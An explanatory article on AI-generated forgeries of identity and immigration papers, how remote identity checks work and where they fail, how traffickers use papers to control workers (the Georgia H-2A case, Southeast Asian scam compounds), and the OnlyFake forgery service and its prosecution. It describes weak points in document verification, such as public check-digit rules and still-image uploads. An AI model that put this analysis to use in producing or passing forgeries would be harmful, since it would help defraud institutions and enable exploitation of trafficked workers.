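# AI-generated forgery of passports, visas and work permits, and its use against trafficked workers

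## Identity documents and how they are checked at a distance

AI-generated document forgery is the use of image-making software to produce pictures of passports, identity cards, driving licences, visas and work permits that no government issued. The product is usually an image file that someone uploads to a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange, a recruiter or an employer, so the recipient never handles a physical document. Online services have sold such images since about 2021, and general-purpose image models have been able to produce them since 2025. Traffickers used false papers to move and control workers long before that, so the subject is relevant to forced labour as well as bank fraud.

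In a hypothetical case, a cleaning company advertises jobs online and an applicant uploads a photograph of a passport's data page. The page shows a woman's portrait, the name Anna Maria Eriksson, a birth date of 12 August 1974, the nationality "Utopian" and the number L898902C3. Those details come from the specimen page in *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021), the international standard for passports and visas from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. What can the company learn from the picture?

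The company can learn that somebody had an image file with these details. It can compare the details with each other, and it may notice that the specimen expired on 15 April 2012. It can't tell whether Utopia's passport office ever issued that number, whether a booklet exists, or whether the applicant is Eriksson. Even a genuine passport wouldn't show whether she is allowed to clean offices in the country where the company operates.

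### What each paper proves

A state issues a passport to certify a citizen's identity and nationality. A visa, issued by the destination country, allows the holder to travel there and ask to enter for a stated purpose and period. Border officers can normally still refuse entry, and a tourist visa gives no right to take a job. A work permit is the destination country's permission to work, often for one employer, in one occupation, until a fixed date. Some countries print that permission on the visa or a residence card, while others record it in a database.

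A passport, identity card or driving licence establishes identity, while a visa or work permit establishes permission and needs an identity document beside it to show whose permission it is. Banks run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, and employers run right-to-work checks to establish whether a new worker may legally take the job.

ICAO sets a common machine-readable format for passports and visas, but work permits have no worldwide format. An employer will at least have seen permits from its own country, but a worker abroad who receives a picture of a permit for a country she has never visited has almost nothing to compare it with.

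### Four ways a document can be false

A counterfeit is a document that somebody without authority made from scratch. An altered document is a genuine one in which somebody has changed the portrait, a date or a name. A fraudulently obtained document is physically genuine, because the proper office produced it, but the applicant got it by lying, by bribery or under duress. In the remaining case, somebody uses another person's genuine, unaltered document.

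The United Nations treaty on the smuggling of migrants, a companion to its *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons*, defines a "fraudulent travel or identity document" to include one that is falsely made, materially altered, improperly issued, or used by anyone other than the rightful holder.

Image-making software is most relevant to counterfeits and alterations. With it, a counterfeit can be either a physical object, which someone can hold or photograph for upload, or a digital image that may have no physical document behind it. Even an expert inspection of the document will not expose a borrowed or fraudulently obtained passport, because the document itself is genuine. A checker has to examine the face of the person presenting it or how the issuing office came to grant it.

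### What a photograph keeps

Designers choose a passport's security features on the assumption that an inspector will hold the document. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), which sets the identity-checking rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for inspectors to have magnifiers, ultraviolet lights and barcode readers, and to learn when to touch or tilt a document. An inspector who has only a still photograph cannot check most of the features those tools are meant to examine.

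| Protection | With the document in hand | In a still photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-changing ink, hologram | Changes as the inspector tilts the page | A fixed patch of colour |
| Raised letters and other relief | A fingertip or slanting light finds it | Lost, or at best a faint shadow |
| Microprinting | Legible under a magnifier | Usually too small for the camera |
| Response to ultraviolet and infrared light | Visible with a lamp or a special reader | Absent |
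| Background pattern, layout, typeface | Visible | Survives, as far as the resolution allows |
| Portrait and printed data | Visible | Survives |
| Chip | A reader can fetch the signed data | Absent |

ICAO requires the coded lines at the foot of the page to stay readable in near-infrared light, and it bars the page material from glowing under ultraviolet light except where intended. A border reader can test both properties, but an ordinary phone camera doesn't record either of them.

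A photograph of a document preserves only the security features that a forger can reproduce in an image. Video preserves a little more, since a hologram should move when the applicant tilts the page on request, but a service that accepts a single still image cannot check for this.

### The check digit

The lines of capitals, digits and chevrons at the foot of the data page are the machine-readable zone. They repeat the printed data in a typeface that any standard reader can process. In the specimen, the lower line begins L898902C36. The first nine characters are the passport number, and the 6 is a check digit that the issuing office computes from them.

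ICAO publishes the rule for calculating a check digit. Digits keep their own value, letters run from A = 10 to Z = 35, and the chevron that fills empty positions counts as zero. Each value is multiplied by a weight, with the weights 7, 3 and 1 repeating from left to right. The check digit is the remainder when the sum of the products is divided by 10.

| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
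|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

The products add up to 316, which leaves 6.

If a clerk copying the number types 4 instead of the final 3, the sum becomes 317 and the remainder becomes 7, which doesn't match the printed 6. Because 7, 3 and 1 share no factor with 10, the rule catches every error that replaces a single digit with another. It misses some other errors. Typing the digit 1 instead of the letter L lowers the sum by 140, to 176, which also leaves a remainder of 6. The rule also misses a swap of two neighbouring digits that differ by five.

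Check digits are meant to catch copying errors. ICAO says they let readers "verify that data in the MRZ is correctly interpreted" (MRZ is the machine-readable zone). The rule for calculating them is public and uses no secret, so it works equally well on an invented number. Even a forger who didn't know the rule and picked a digit at random would get it right one time in ten. A wrong check digit is decent evidence of a misreading or a careless forgery, but a correct one is almost no evidence that the document is genuine.

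### The chip signature

Many passports also contain a contactless chip that stores a second copy of the holder's data and portrait. The issuing state signs this copy with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with the state's public certificate can test the signature. The test fails if a forger has changed even one letter of the name or replaced the portrait, and the forger cannot produce a valid new signature without the secret key. A check digit is weaker evidence because a forger can calculate the correct one without any secret.

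Temoshok and colleagues grade a document as "superior", their top grade of evidence, only if a checker can validate its data through the issuer's digital signature and the issuer enrolled the holder in an attended process.

Checking the signature shows whether the data came from the state and stayed unchanged, which exposes invented or altered data but not a genuine passport that someone obtained by fraud or borrowed from a relative. Signed data copied onto another chip would also pass, unless the reader runs a separate test of the chip itself. Many identity cards and driving licences have no chip. The cleaning company can't check the signature from a photograph of a passport, because the photograph contains nothing from the chip. The applicant would have to hold the booklet against a phone or reader that can fetch the data. Newer digital credentials use the same kind of signature without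 the booklet.

### A remote identity check, step by step

A remote identity check uses uploaded images, video and data to decide who a person is without meeting them. NIST's rules divide the work into collecting the evidence, validating it, and verifying that the applicant is the person it was issued to. The rules guide US federal agencies and the companies that check identities on their behalf. Private organisations can choose whether to adopt them. They are still a useful description of a thorough check, which has six steps, though services vary the order.

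During capture, the software opens the camera itself and checks for signs that a physical document is in front of it now. Two kinds of attack target this step. In a presentation attack, the applicant shows the camera something false, such as a forged passport printed on paper or displayed on a second screen. The term also covers a mask or photograph held up to a face camera. In an injection attack, the applicant bypasses the camera and feeds forged images or video directly into the checking software.

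Temoshok and colleagues require providers to look for virtual cameras, emulated devices and jailbroken phones, and they concede that every type of remote check is in some way vulnerable to injected forgeries. NIST slides on the 2025 revision list protections against deepfakes and injection among the additions. A plain upload box skips this step. The applicant picks a file from a folder, so a forger doesn't have to get past a camera check.

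**Document inspection** checks whether the image looks like a genuine, unaltered document of its type. Software matches the format against known examples, searches for traces of editing and compares the machine-readable zone with the printed text. Eriksson's "12 AUG 74", for example, should appear in that zone as 740812. Under NIST's rules, an automated inspection may accept at most one forged document in ten (the missed-forgery rate) and reject at most one genuine document in ten (the false-alarm rate). Products' error rates in tests may differ from these compliance limits.

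A limit of one accepted forgery in ten seems loose when pictures cost almost nothing to make. If a system operated at that limit and each attempt were independent, a forger with ten tries would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance is probably lower, because a flaw that exposes one picture is likely to recur in the next. Still, the risk from repeated attempts explains why the same rules recommend watching for bursts of applications and for the same device being used under new names.

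**Comparison with issuer data.** The checker asks the issuing authority, or a source with access to its records, whether the details on the document match a record. For US driving licences, a shared verification service gives access to state records. This step exposes an invented identity even when the image of the document is convincing, but it fails when the forger has used a real person's stolen details.

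Of the steps in checking a foreign passport, an employer is least likely to be able to compare it with the issuing state's records, because few states let private companies abroad query their passport files. The United Nations trafficking protocol obliges a state to verify, within a reasonable time, documents issued in its name and suspected of use in trafficking, but only when another state requests it.

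Face-matching software compares the portrait on the document with a new picture of the applicant. This comparison is the main defence against a borrowed passport. NIST's rules allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false rejection in 100, far stricter than the limits for document inspection.

Comparing an applicant's face with the portrait on a document may offer no protection against a digital forgery, because the forger puts the applicant's own face in the portrait. The comparison helps only if the checker uses a portrait from the issuer's records or from a signed chip. The rules permit comparison with stored records, but they also accept the portrait on the document itself.

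The service also runs a liveness check to test whether a living person is present, because a photograph or recording of somebody else's face might pass the match. The rules require that fewer than 7% of impostor attempts with a false face succeed. The liveness check does not test the document, so an applicant who shows their own live face and a forged passport still passes it.

Trained human reviewers check either every case or only those the software could not settle. NIST's rules require reviewers to be trained in authentic layouts, security features and common signs of tampering, and to be reassessed every year. In a live video session, the reviewer must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between their face and the camera, because this may cause forged video to break up. Under the same rules, providers must also guard against staff who collude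 with applicants. Honest applicants need human review too, because someone has to correct the software when it rejects a genuine document.

Looking at a picture is cheap, but issuer lookups and trained reviewers cost money for every applicant. A low-priced automated service is therefore likely to cut those first, and may keep the camera, inspection and face steps. An employer who accepts a scan by email skips controlled capture, issuer data, the face match and the liveness check. The only check left is a glance at the document by someone who may never have held a Utopian passport. Even all six steps together establish only identity. The country of employment decides whether Eriksson may work, so the company also needs that country's records or a permit it can verify.

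### Trafficking, smuggling and forced labour

The people behind such an upload may be committing different offences, or may be victims of them. The United Nations protocol adopted in 2000, often called the Palermo Protocol, defines trafficking in persons as recruiting, moving, harbouring or receiving people, by means such as force, deception or abuse of a vulnerable position, in order to exploit them. The victim's consent is irrelevant if the trafficker used any of those means, and the definition does not require them if the victim is under 18. The companion protocol defines people smuggling as procuring someone's illegal entry into a country for financial or other material gain. This definition does not require exploitation, though states must treat exploitation as an aggravating circumstance. The International Labour Organization's older *Forced Labour Convention* (1930) defines forced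 labour as work or service exacted from a person "under the menace of any penalty", for which the person did not volunteer. Andrees (2008) quotes this definition in *Forced Labour and Human Trafficking*, a handbook for labour inspectors, and adds that the legality of the employment makes no difference. A cleaner who works on a forged permit can therefore be in forced labour, just as one with genuine papers can.

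## How papers are used to move and hold trafficked workers

Traffickers use papers to get workers across a border and then to stop them leaving. Much of this needs no forgery, because a recruiter can get a genuine visa by lying to a government, and a foreman can lock away a worker's real passport.

### From the offer to the seizure

The worker first sees an advertisement. In July 2026, Amy Pope, director general of the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, described how people are recruited into online scam compounds, the guarded sites in South-East Asia where captives defraud strangers over the internet. She said the advertisements appear mostly on social media and "present completely as a regular job" (UNOG Newsroom, *Human trafficking in online scams*). A contract or a visa may follow, which makes the offer more believable because an employer or a government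 seems to back it.

Many recruits then travel on tourist visas, according to Pope. Even if the visa is genuine, the worker may break immigration law as soon as she starts work. Others travel on work visas that the state issued because a sponsor lied. Some recruiters also seem to have help at the border, which would leave them little need for forged visas. Victims told UN investigators that officers who appeared to coordinate with recruiters hurried them through immigration, according to Global Issues' *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026).

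A recruiter may also place a worker under a false name or age, using a borrowed passport, a forged one, or a genuine one that the passport office issued on the basis of a false birth certificate. Prosecutors do not have to prove force or deception when the victim is under 18, but a document that gives a 16-year-old girl's age as 19 hides that she is a minor. A false name makes a worker harder to find, because relatives and consular staff will search for a name that appears nowhere in the employer's records.

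Traffickers usually take workers' passports soon after they arrive. *Tricked into a Life of Online Scamming in Southeast Asia* (2025), an IOM story reprinted by Human Wrongs Watch, describes a man called Samuel whose recruiters promised him work in a warehouse a few hours from Bangkok. A man posing as an immigration officer rushed him and his companions through their entry to Thailand. After an eight-hour drive, armed men forced them across a river into Myanmar. Their captors then took their passports, supposedly to process their visas. The pretext is plausible because an honest employer may also need a worker's passport for a few days to register a permit.

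Police have known of this pattern since at least March 2022. That month, according to INTERPOL's *Human trafficking*, officers on an operation coordinated by the international police organisation began to hear of job-seekers who had answered false advertisements, travelled to Cambodia and had to hand over their passports on arrival.

### Operation Blooming Onion, document by document

Court records from Operation Blooming Onion, a US investigation, are detailed enough to show how each paper was used. The case concerned farms in Georgia and the H-2A visa, which admits foreign farm workers for a limited period. The information comes from guilty pleas, testimony that the sentencing judge believed, and an indictment. The indictment's claims are allegations except where a defendant admitted them.

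The papers began with Form I-129, a petition in which an American sponsor declares under penalty of law that it needs foreign workers. ProPublica's *The H-2A Visa Trap* reports that Charles King, a blueberry farmer, estimated he needed 150 workers but signed a petition for twice as many on the advice of Javier Sanchez Mendoza Jr., a 21-year-old labour broker who had plans for the rest. The indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Maria Leticia Patricio* alleges that the whole network had filed false petitions for more than 71,000 workers since 2015, on which the government issued thousands of visas.

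Those visas were real. The falsehood was in the petition, which a border officer reading a visa doesn't see.

The programme's rules require the sponsor to pay for the visa and the journey and forbid recruitment fees, but Mendoza charged some applicants thousands of dollars. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three men sentenced to federal prison on charges related to human trafficking*, he admitted to unlawfully charging more than 500 people and to withholding workers' identification papers while he threatened them and their families.

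One of the recruits, whom ProPublica calls Sofi, was a 24-year-old single mother from a farming town in Mexico. The photograph on her visa application caught Mendoza's attention, and he offered to waive most of her fee. On paper, she would work only for King, for up to ten months, at just under $11 an hour. Before her bus left Monterrey, one of Mendoza's associates gave every passenger a stack of cash to hide on their body. Anyone caught by customs officers was to say the money was their own.

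Mendoza took Sofi's passport when the bus reached Georgia in September 2018. When another woman in the same motel room asked for hers back, he told her that if she left, it would be without her passport. He kept Sofi in his house instead of sending her to the fields. She worked there without pay, receiving wire transfers for him and writing the workers' cheques. The judge found that he also raped her there.

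Within a few months he added a marriage licence. He drove Sofi to a courthouse, threatened to have her deported unless she signed a piece of paper, and told her what it was only afterwards. He never completed the formalities, so they were not married, but she didn't find that out until she had escaped. Until then, the licence gave him the same hold over her as a valid one would have.

Sofi fled in 2019. Mendoza kidnapped her at knifepoint, and police found her the same day. She told them which of his phones held the records of illegal fees. Federal investigators later seized a large number of passports from defendants in the wider case. Mendoza pleaded guilty to conspiracy to engage in forced labour and was sentenced to 30 years in prison.

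In a related case, Aurelio Medina was sentenced to 64 months in prison after admitting that he had charged workers for visas and withheld their documents. His accomplice, Yordon Velazquez Victoria, had let Medina use Velazquez Victoria's name to apply for workers. The employer's name on those papers was therefore misleading, even though the workers' names could all be accurate.

Courts were much more lenient with the people who had signed and filed the paperwork. Maria Patricio, the central figure in the indictment, received a year and a day for conspiracy to commit mail fraud. The 15 petitions she filed led to harm to 42 people, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, and her sentence was shorter than some others because she had less direct contact with the workers. King also received a year and a day. Restitution from all the defendants totaled more than $1.3 million, according to The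 Georgia Virtue's *Last 3 Defendants Sentenced in South Georgia Farm Worker Human Smuggling Case*. The indictment had put the network's illegal profit at over $200 million.

### How papers keep a worker in place

Without a passport, a worker can't board a flight home or easily show a police officer who she is. Her consulate can issue a replacement, but she has to know that and get away for long enough to reach the consulate and apply. Sofi spoke no English and knew nobody in Georgia she could ask.

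A worker with a valid visa may still fear the police. An H-2A worker's legal status depends on staying with the employer who sponsored the visa, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution notes, so a worker who leaves an abusive employer can become deportable. Mendoza used this constantly. When he was angry, he told Sofi he would call immigration.

An employer can also wait for a worker's visa to expire. AgroLatam's *H-2A worker trafficking charges* (2026) describes a separate case covering farms in Virginia, Florida and North Carolina. US prosecutors allege that three defendants confiscated workers' passports and visas and kept housing the workers in the country after the visas had expired. If the allegations are true, the workers entered lawfully and then lost their status while the defendants held the documents that showed the expiry date.

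Mendoza controlled Sofi through her hope of getting another visa as much as by seizing her passport. After four months he let her go home to Mexico to see her father, who had cancer, but warned her that he would have her blacklisted from the H-2A programme if she didn't return. She thought about staying in Mexico, but she believed the threat and went back to Georgia to finish the ten months so that she could apply for another visa with an honest broker.

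Debt can also keep workers from leaving. Prosecutors in the Virginia case allege that recruiters charged significant fees that put workers in debt before they arrived, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Mexican Citizens Charged*. Suppose the fee is $3,000. A worker earning $11 an hour makes $88 in an eight-hour day, so she needs about 34 days' full pay to clear the debt. Mendoza's recruiters told people that a day's pay in Georgia was more than many of them earned in a week at home. If that was true, a worker who went home would need at least 34 weeks' pay to clear the same debt. This gives her a strong reason to stay, and while she stays, the person she fears decides whether she gets paid.

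### Why a forged permit can be worse than none

If Eriksson, the applicant with the Utopian passport, were a real cleaner whose recruiter had taken her genuine passport and given her no permit, going to the police might get her in trouble for working illegally. But she could give her true name, say who has her passport, and ask Utopia to confirm her identity.

Suppose the recruiter has also given her a forged work permit with her portrait on it, and she has shown it to an employer. The first thing an officer learns about her is that she used a forgery. US law makes it a crime to use, possess or even receive certain forged immigration documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1524*. For a forged passport, the statute published on GovInfo allows up to ten years in prison for a first or second offence, even without any link to terrorism or drugs.

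The passport offence requires that the person acted "willfully and knowingly", which protects a worker whom the recruiter has fooled. But once the recruiter tells her that the document is false and makes her keep using it, she can no longer say that she didn't know. She then has to persuade somebody, perhaps through an interpreter, that he forced her to use a forgery with her face on it. The cash on Mendoza's bus had a similar effect, since every passenger who crossed the border with it had something to hide from the authorities.

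A trafficker who reports his own worker for having a forged permit risks being investigated himself, because the permit is also evidence against whoever supplied it. That risk should deter a local employer who has her on his payroll, but it deters a recruiter in another country much less, particularly if the worker knows him only by a first name and a phone number.

This argument rests on the wording of the statutes and the threats workers describe. It doesn't establish how often traffickers use forged permits this way, and it applies equally to permits forged by hand and those forged with an image model.

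### What IOM said in July 2026

An IOM press release of 28 July 2026, reprinted by Island Times as *Trapped Behind the Scam* (2026), describes people who answer fake job advertisements and are then locked in scam compounds without their documents, under constant surveillance and in debt bondage. Pope told reporters that the victims came from "over 80 different countries".

News reports on the announcement give different figures for how many people this involves. They include Reuters' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026), the Associated Press' *Criminal gangs increasingly lure victims to work in online scam centers* (2026) and Shelton's *UN says online scam center trafficking is skyrocketing* (2026) for Deutsche Welle. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) had published its own estimate five months earlier in *A Wicked Problem* (2026).

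| Account | Number of people | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| IOM's release | Hundreds of thousands | People trafficked into online scams worldwide, over no stated period |
| Associated Press | Hundreds of thousands | The same |
| UNOG Newsroom | Hundreds of thousands | People trafficked each year |
| Reuters | Tens of thousands | People trafficked, in a figure that Reuters attributes to IOM |
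| Shelton | Some 300,000 | People whom the centres now exploit |
| OHCHR | At least 300,000 | The whole scam workforce, managers included |

IOM itself wrote "hundreds of thousands". Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating everyone in the compounds as trafficked. OHCHR's figure of 300,000 covers the whole workforce, and the office says most of them had been deceived about the work or the conditions. That would be more than 150,000 people, which is near IOM's phrase and well above "tens of thousands". The annual version has the least support, because the release gives no yearly rate.

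These figures are all estimates. IOM can document far fewer cases from its own work, having assisted more than 3,500 people from 39 countries between 2022 and 2025.

Pope also said that because so many victims travel on tourist visas, an applicant should ask the recruiter, "will you help me to get the proper visa". That question is useful for someone with an offer like Samuel's, but it would not have helped Sofi, because Mendoza got her the visa that the job required. A dishonest recruiter can also answer yes and send a picture of a permit.

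### The law on seized papers

The Palermo Protocol has two articles on documents. Article 12 requires states, within their available means, to produce travel and identity documents that people can't easily misuse or falsify, and to prevent their unlawful creation, issue and use. Article 13 requires states to verify a suspect document when another state asks. Neither article mentions an employer who keeps a worker's genuine passport.

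The International Labour Organization lists the retention of identity documents among its eleven indicators of forced labour. It asks whether workers can get their documents back on demand and whether they feel able to leave without losing them. An employer who stores passports in a safe and returns them on request would probably pass, but Mendoza failed on both counts.

In the United States, seizing papers can be a separate crime. Section 1592 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Unlawful conduct with respect to documents in furtherance of trafficking* (2019), applies to anyone who knowingly destroys, conceals, removes, confiscates or possesses another person's passport, immigration document or government identification. The offender must act in the course of a trafficking or forced-labour offence, with intent to commit one, or to keep a trafficking victim working by restricting her movement.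 The maximum sentence is five years.

The section covers any "actual or purported" document, so it also protects workers whose papers are false. A trafficker who confiscates a forged passport commits the same offence as one who confiscates a genuine passport.

The Blooming Onion indictment alleges that the network held workers' identification documents "hostage", but its opening page doesn't list a charge under section 1592. The charges listed there are mail fraud, forced labour, money laundering, witness tampering and related conspiracies. Prosecutors may have seen little need for a section 1592 charge, since a seized passport also helps to prove forced labour, and Mendoza's 30-year sentence for conspiracy to commit forced labour is six times the maximum under section 1592.

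### Whether states punish the victims

A forged permit gives a trafficker power over the worker carrying it only if she expects the authorities to punish her. The non-punishment principle is meant to remove that expectation. Under this principle, states should not penalise trafficked people for offences their traffickers made them commit, including using false papers.

OHCHR traces the principle to a set of UN principles and guidelines on human rights and trafficking, and to article 14 of the 2015 anti-trafficking convention of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The earlier Palermo Protocol doesn't contain the principle. The ASEAN convention only calls for governments to consider, in appropriate cases, not holding victims liable for unlawful acts directly related to the trafficking.

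US law only partly protects trafficking victims from prosecution for document offences. Section 1592 exempts them, but only from the offence it creates. The exemption gives a defence to a worker whose boss made her guard a drawer of passports, but not to one who showed an employer a forged passport. In the findings of the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000, Congress said that victims should not be inappropriately punished for acts such as using false documents, but that finding is a statement of policy and doesn't create a defence.

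Practice often falls short of the principle. Global Issues, summarising OHCHR's findings, reports that many victims released from the compounds end up in immigration detention, pay fines for visa violations or face prosecution for crimes their captors forced them to commit. Pope said IOM sees "many of the survivors" identified as criminals. Neither agency gives a rate. Calculating one would require officials to screen the people they free, and OHCHR reports lasting gaps in that screening. In February 2025, some 7,000 people came out of compounds along the Thai-Myanmar border in just over two weeks.

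The US agency Homeland Security Investigations, which led the Georgia case, promised to consider temporary permission to stay for "victims and witnesses who cooperate" and to try to keep them out of immigration proceedings while the case lasted, according to ICE's *Human trafficking, forced labor charges*. Sofi cooperated by helping agents read Mendoza's records, finding other victims for them and testifying at his sentencing in March 2022. In October 2023, almost four years after her rescue, the government approved a trafficking victim's visa for her son, but she was still waiting for her own. He now carries a photocopy of his passport and visa in his school backpack, in case immigration agents mistake him for a child without papers.

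## OnlyFake, 2021 to 2026: the service, the reporting and the prosecution

From about 2021, a website called OnlyFake sold pictures of passports and driving licences for about $15 each, in whatever name the customer typed. The site needed nothing from a government to make these pictures, whereas the network in the Georgia case needed a government to issue its visas. The public record on OnlyFake is unusually full because journalists tested the service, the FBI bought from it, and the man who built it pleaded guilty and then gave an interview.

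### The test at OKX

In February 2024, the technology news site 404 Media brought OnlyFake to wide attention with its investigation *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*. The reporters ordered a California driving licence and chose the name, address, expiry date and signature. OnlyFake almost instantly produced a picture of the card lying on a fluffy carpet, as if its owner had photographed it there.

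Many websites ask for a photograph of an identity card because it suggests that the applicant has the card. OnlyFake's customers could get a picture of a card lying on a carpet without having a physical card. They could also choose a picture that looked like a flat scan, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*.

404 Media then used a second picture from the site to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The picture, of a British passport, was accepted on the first try, according to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a fraud-prevention blog post. Antipov (2026), in *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН*, a Russian-language account of the affair, describes the identity as fictional.

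If so, OKX can't have successfully compared the passport with British records, which would have had no such holder. It also can't have tested a chip signature from a picture. Inspecting the image was the main remaining way to catch the forgery, but it failed.

A single success doesn't show whether OKX's check stopped most other forgeries or hardly any. But even if the check accepted only one forgery in ten, which is NIST's limit, a customer would spend only about $150 on pictures for each account opened, on average, assuming each attempt were independent. Antipov reports that, according to former OKX employees, the exchange tightened its checks after the test.

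OnlyFake went offline soon after the story appeared. Its owner had told 404 Media that he planned to add a selfie generator. A customer whose fake passport showed an invented face would have needed a matching selfie to pass a face comparison, though a still picture alone would not pass a check that requires live video.

### How much of it was AI

OnlyFake announced on its Telegram account that "the era of rendering documents using Photoshop is coming to an end." The owner, who called himself John Wick, attributed the documents to "neural networks", software that learns a task from examples. Image models are neural networks, so this suggested that AI was drawing the documents. He also claimed that the site's "generators" could make up to 20,000 documents a day and that a customer could produce hundreds at once from a spreadsheet.

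404 Media put "neural networks" in quotation marks in its headline. It said it had "not seen evidence that the service uses generative AI tools", as quoted in Resistant AI's *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud*.

The alternative explanation was that OnlyFake used templates, editable copies of a document's layout into which software inserts the customer's details. A template gets the emblem, background pattern and typeface right because someone copied them from a real document, and a few lines of code can calculate the check digits. An image model generates everything from scratch, including the letters. Pictures made from one template also tend to repeat the same small layout errors, whereas an image model is more likely to make new errors each time.

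Resistant AI, a company that sells software for detecting forged documents, argued that OnlyFake relied on templates. It noted that the image generators of the time produced inconsistent results and struggled with text, holograms and machine-readable zones. This argument rested only on what the technology could do, and the company acknowledged that it would not hold for long.

Its better evidence came from OnlyFake's own FAQ. One question was whether a customer could download the picture as a Photoshop file, which keeps the text, portrait and background in separate layers. OnlyFake answered no, because the customer could then steal all its templates. A service that generated each document from scratch would have had no templates to protect. Antipov also reports that competitors attacked the site and tried to steal the templates.

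Resistant AI did think OnlyFake used AI for the portraits and signatures, though it based this on the site's marketing. The company sells detection software, so it gains from public alarm about forgery, but here it argued that the most alarming claim was mostly wrong.

Yurii Nazarenko, the man behind OnlyFake, gave his own account in November 2026 to the reporter who had first exposed him. Nazarenko is a Ukrainian who grew up outside Odesa. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes him at a desk in his grandfather's apartment, editing scans of passports in Photoshop pixel by pixel. He changed the portrait and the coded lines and matched the quirks of each country's passport. A good forgery could take him a week.

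Nazarenko then made templates to speed up the work, and built a website that filled them in automatically with each customer's data. He added generative AI only later, when it became widely available, so his 2024 advertising exaggerated the role of neural networks but did not invent it. Nazarenko made his living from false documents, so his word alone is weak evidence. But this account agrees with the answer about stolen templates, and by November 2026 he was no longer selling images and had no commercial reason to exaggerate the role of AI.

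It is less clear which parts of the pictures the AI made. Antipov, retelling the interview, says it generated faces and backgrounds, while Resistant AI had inferred faces and signatures. Neither account is first-hand. Generated backgrounds would have been useful to the business, since a bank may become suspicious if it receives twenty licences photographed on the same carpet, but the claim that the AI made them needs better support than a retelling.

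According to eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty*, prosecutors said AI made the automation and scale possible. In his own account, Nazarenko put the automation first. The Justice Department's announcement of his plea doesn't mention AI, and the charge didn't depend on it.

Resistant AI thought the real escalation was that OnlyFake combined bulk production with generated portraits and signatures. A criminal with a leaked list of names, addresses and birth dates used to need a convincing document for each person, with a different face on each. OnlyFake could make these documents in a batch, and because the details belonged to real people, checking only the text against issuer records might not expose the forgeries.

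### The letter about North Korean workers

The first 404 Media story frightened Nazarenko. He told Cox (2026), in *An AI Fraud Kingpin's Confessions*, that he destroyed his laptop, got rid of his emails and bought a new phone because he expected the police at his door.

In the same month, according to Antipov, a group of United Nations experts contacted OnlyFake. They wrote that North Korean IT workers had used the service to get false passports and driving licences, which helped them register under other names with freelance marketplaces, social networks and payment services. The experts asked for information, and Nazarenko refused.

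The group was probably the UN Panel of Experts that monitored sanctions against North Korea. Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year* quotes a finding from the panel's report of 7 March 2024 that some workers "use false nationalities and identity cards". This is consistent with the letter, but the quoted passage concerns North Koreans working abroad in general, including builders and hospitality staff, and doesn't name OnlyFake.

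The report covered July 2023 to January 2024, and the letter came after that. The experts could not pursue the matter in a later report because Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate, as 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) explains, making the March report their last.

Cox, who also interviewed Nazarenko's lawyer and read court records, likewise reports that North Korean IT workers used the site. The letter is probably real, because Nazarenko had little to gain by inventing one that makes his business look worse. It shows that the experts believed North Koreans were among his customers, but it doesn't establish how many there were, how many pictures they bought, or whether any employer hired one because of an OnlyFake document.

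### The purchases, the plea and the sentence

OnlyFake came back online, and Resistant AI found it moving from one web address to another after the publicity. In May and June 2024, undercover FBI agents bought five documents from it. According to Frank on Fraud's summary of the indictment, these were a New York identity card, a New York driving licence, a US passport, a US passport card and a Social Security card.

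The site carried a disclaimer that customers could use its products only "as a joke for friends". According to the same summary, a customer-service representative still gave one of the agents tips for getting the pictures past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks. The indictment also alleged that Nazarenko knew people were buying his forgeries in bulk on forums that criminals commonly used. Antipov reports that Nazarenko later admitted he used to justify the sales to himself by holding the buyer responsible for whatever happened next.

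Nazarenko's products helped other people avoid records that could connect money to them. He took payment in cryptocurrency but cashed it out through an exchange account in his own name, so the exchange had a record that could connect the money to him.

Romania extradited him to the United States in September 2025. On 26 February 2026 he pleaded guilty in Manhattan to one count of conspiring to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, which carries a maximum of 15 years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. The court later dismissed six other counts at the prosecutors' request, according to *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), which the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti based on court files.

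On 26 June, Judge Margaret Garnett decided that the year OnlyFake's creator had already spent in custody was punishment enough (Brush, 2026, *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*). He probably spent some months of that year in custody in Romania, since he had been in the United States for only about nine months.

He had planned to fly out of New York straight after the hearing, but immigration officers took him to a detention centre in Newark, where he stayed for about two months. His lawyers asked the court to let him go to Moldova or Romania, then withdrew the request. He was back in Ukraine in August and later moved to Thailand.

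Nazarenko's sentence is close to the year and a day that Maria Patricio received for filing false visa petitions in the Georgia case. Javier Sanchez Mendoza Jr., who held the workers in that case, got 30 years. Both Patricio and Nazarenko supplied papers and had little or no contact with the people those papers might harm. Two cases are too few to establish how American courts treat suppliers, but they give sellers in other countries little reason to fear a long sentence.

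### Charging someone over a picture

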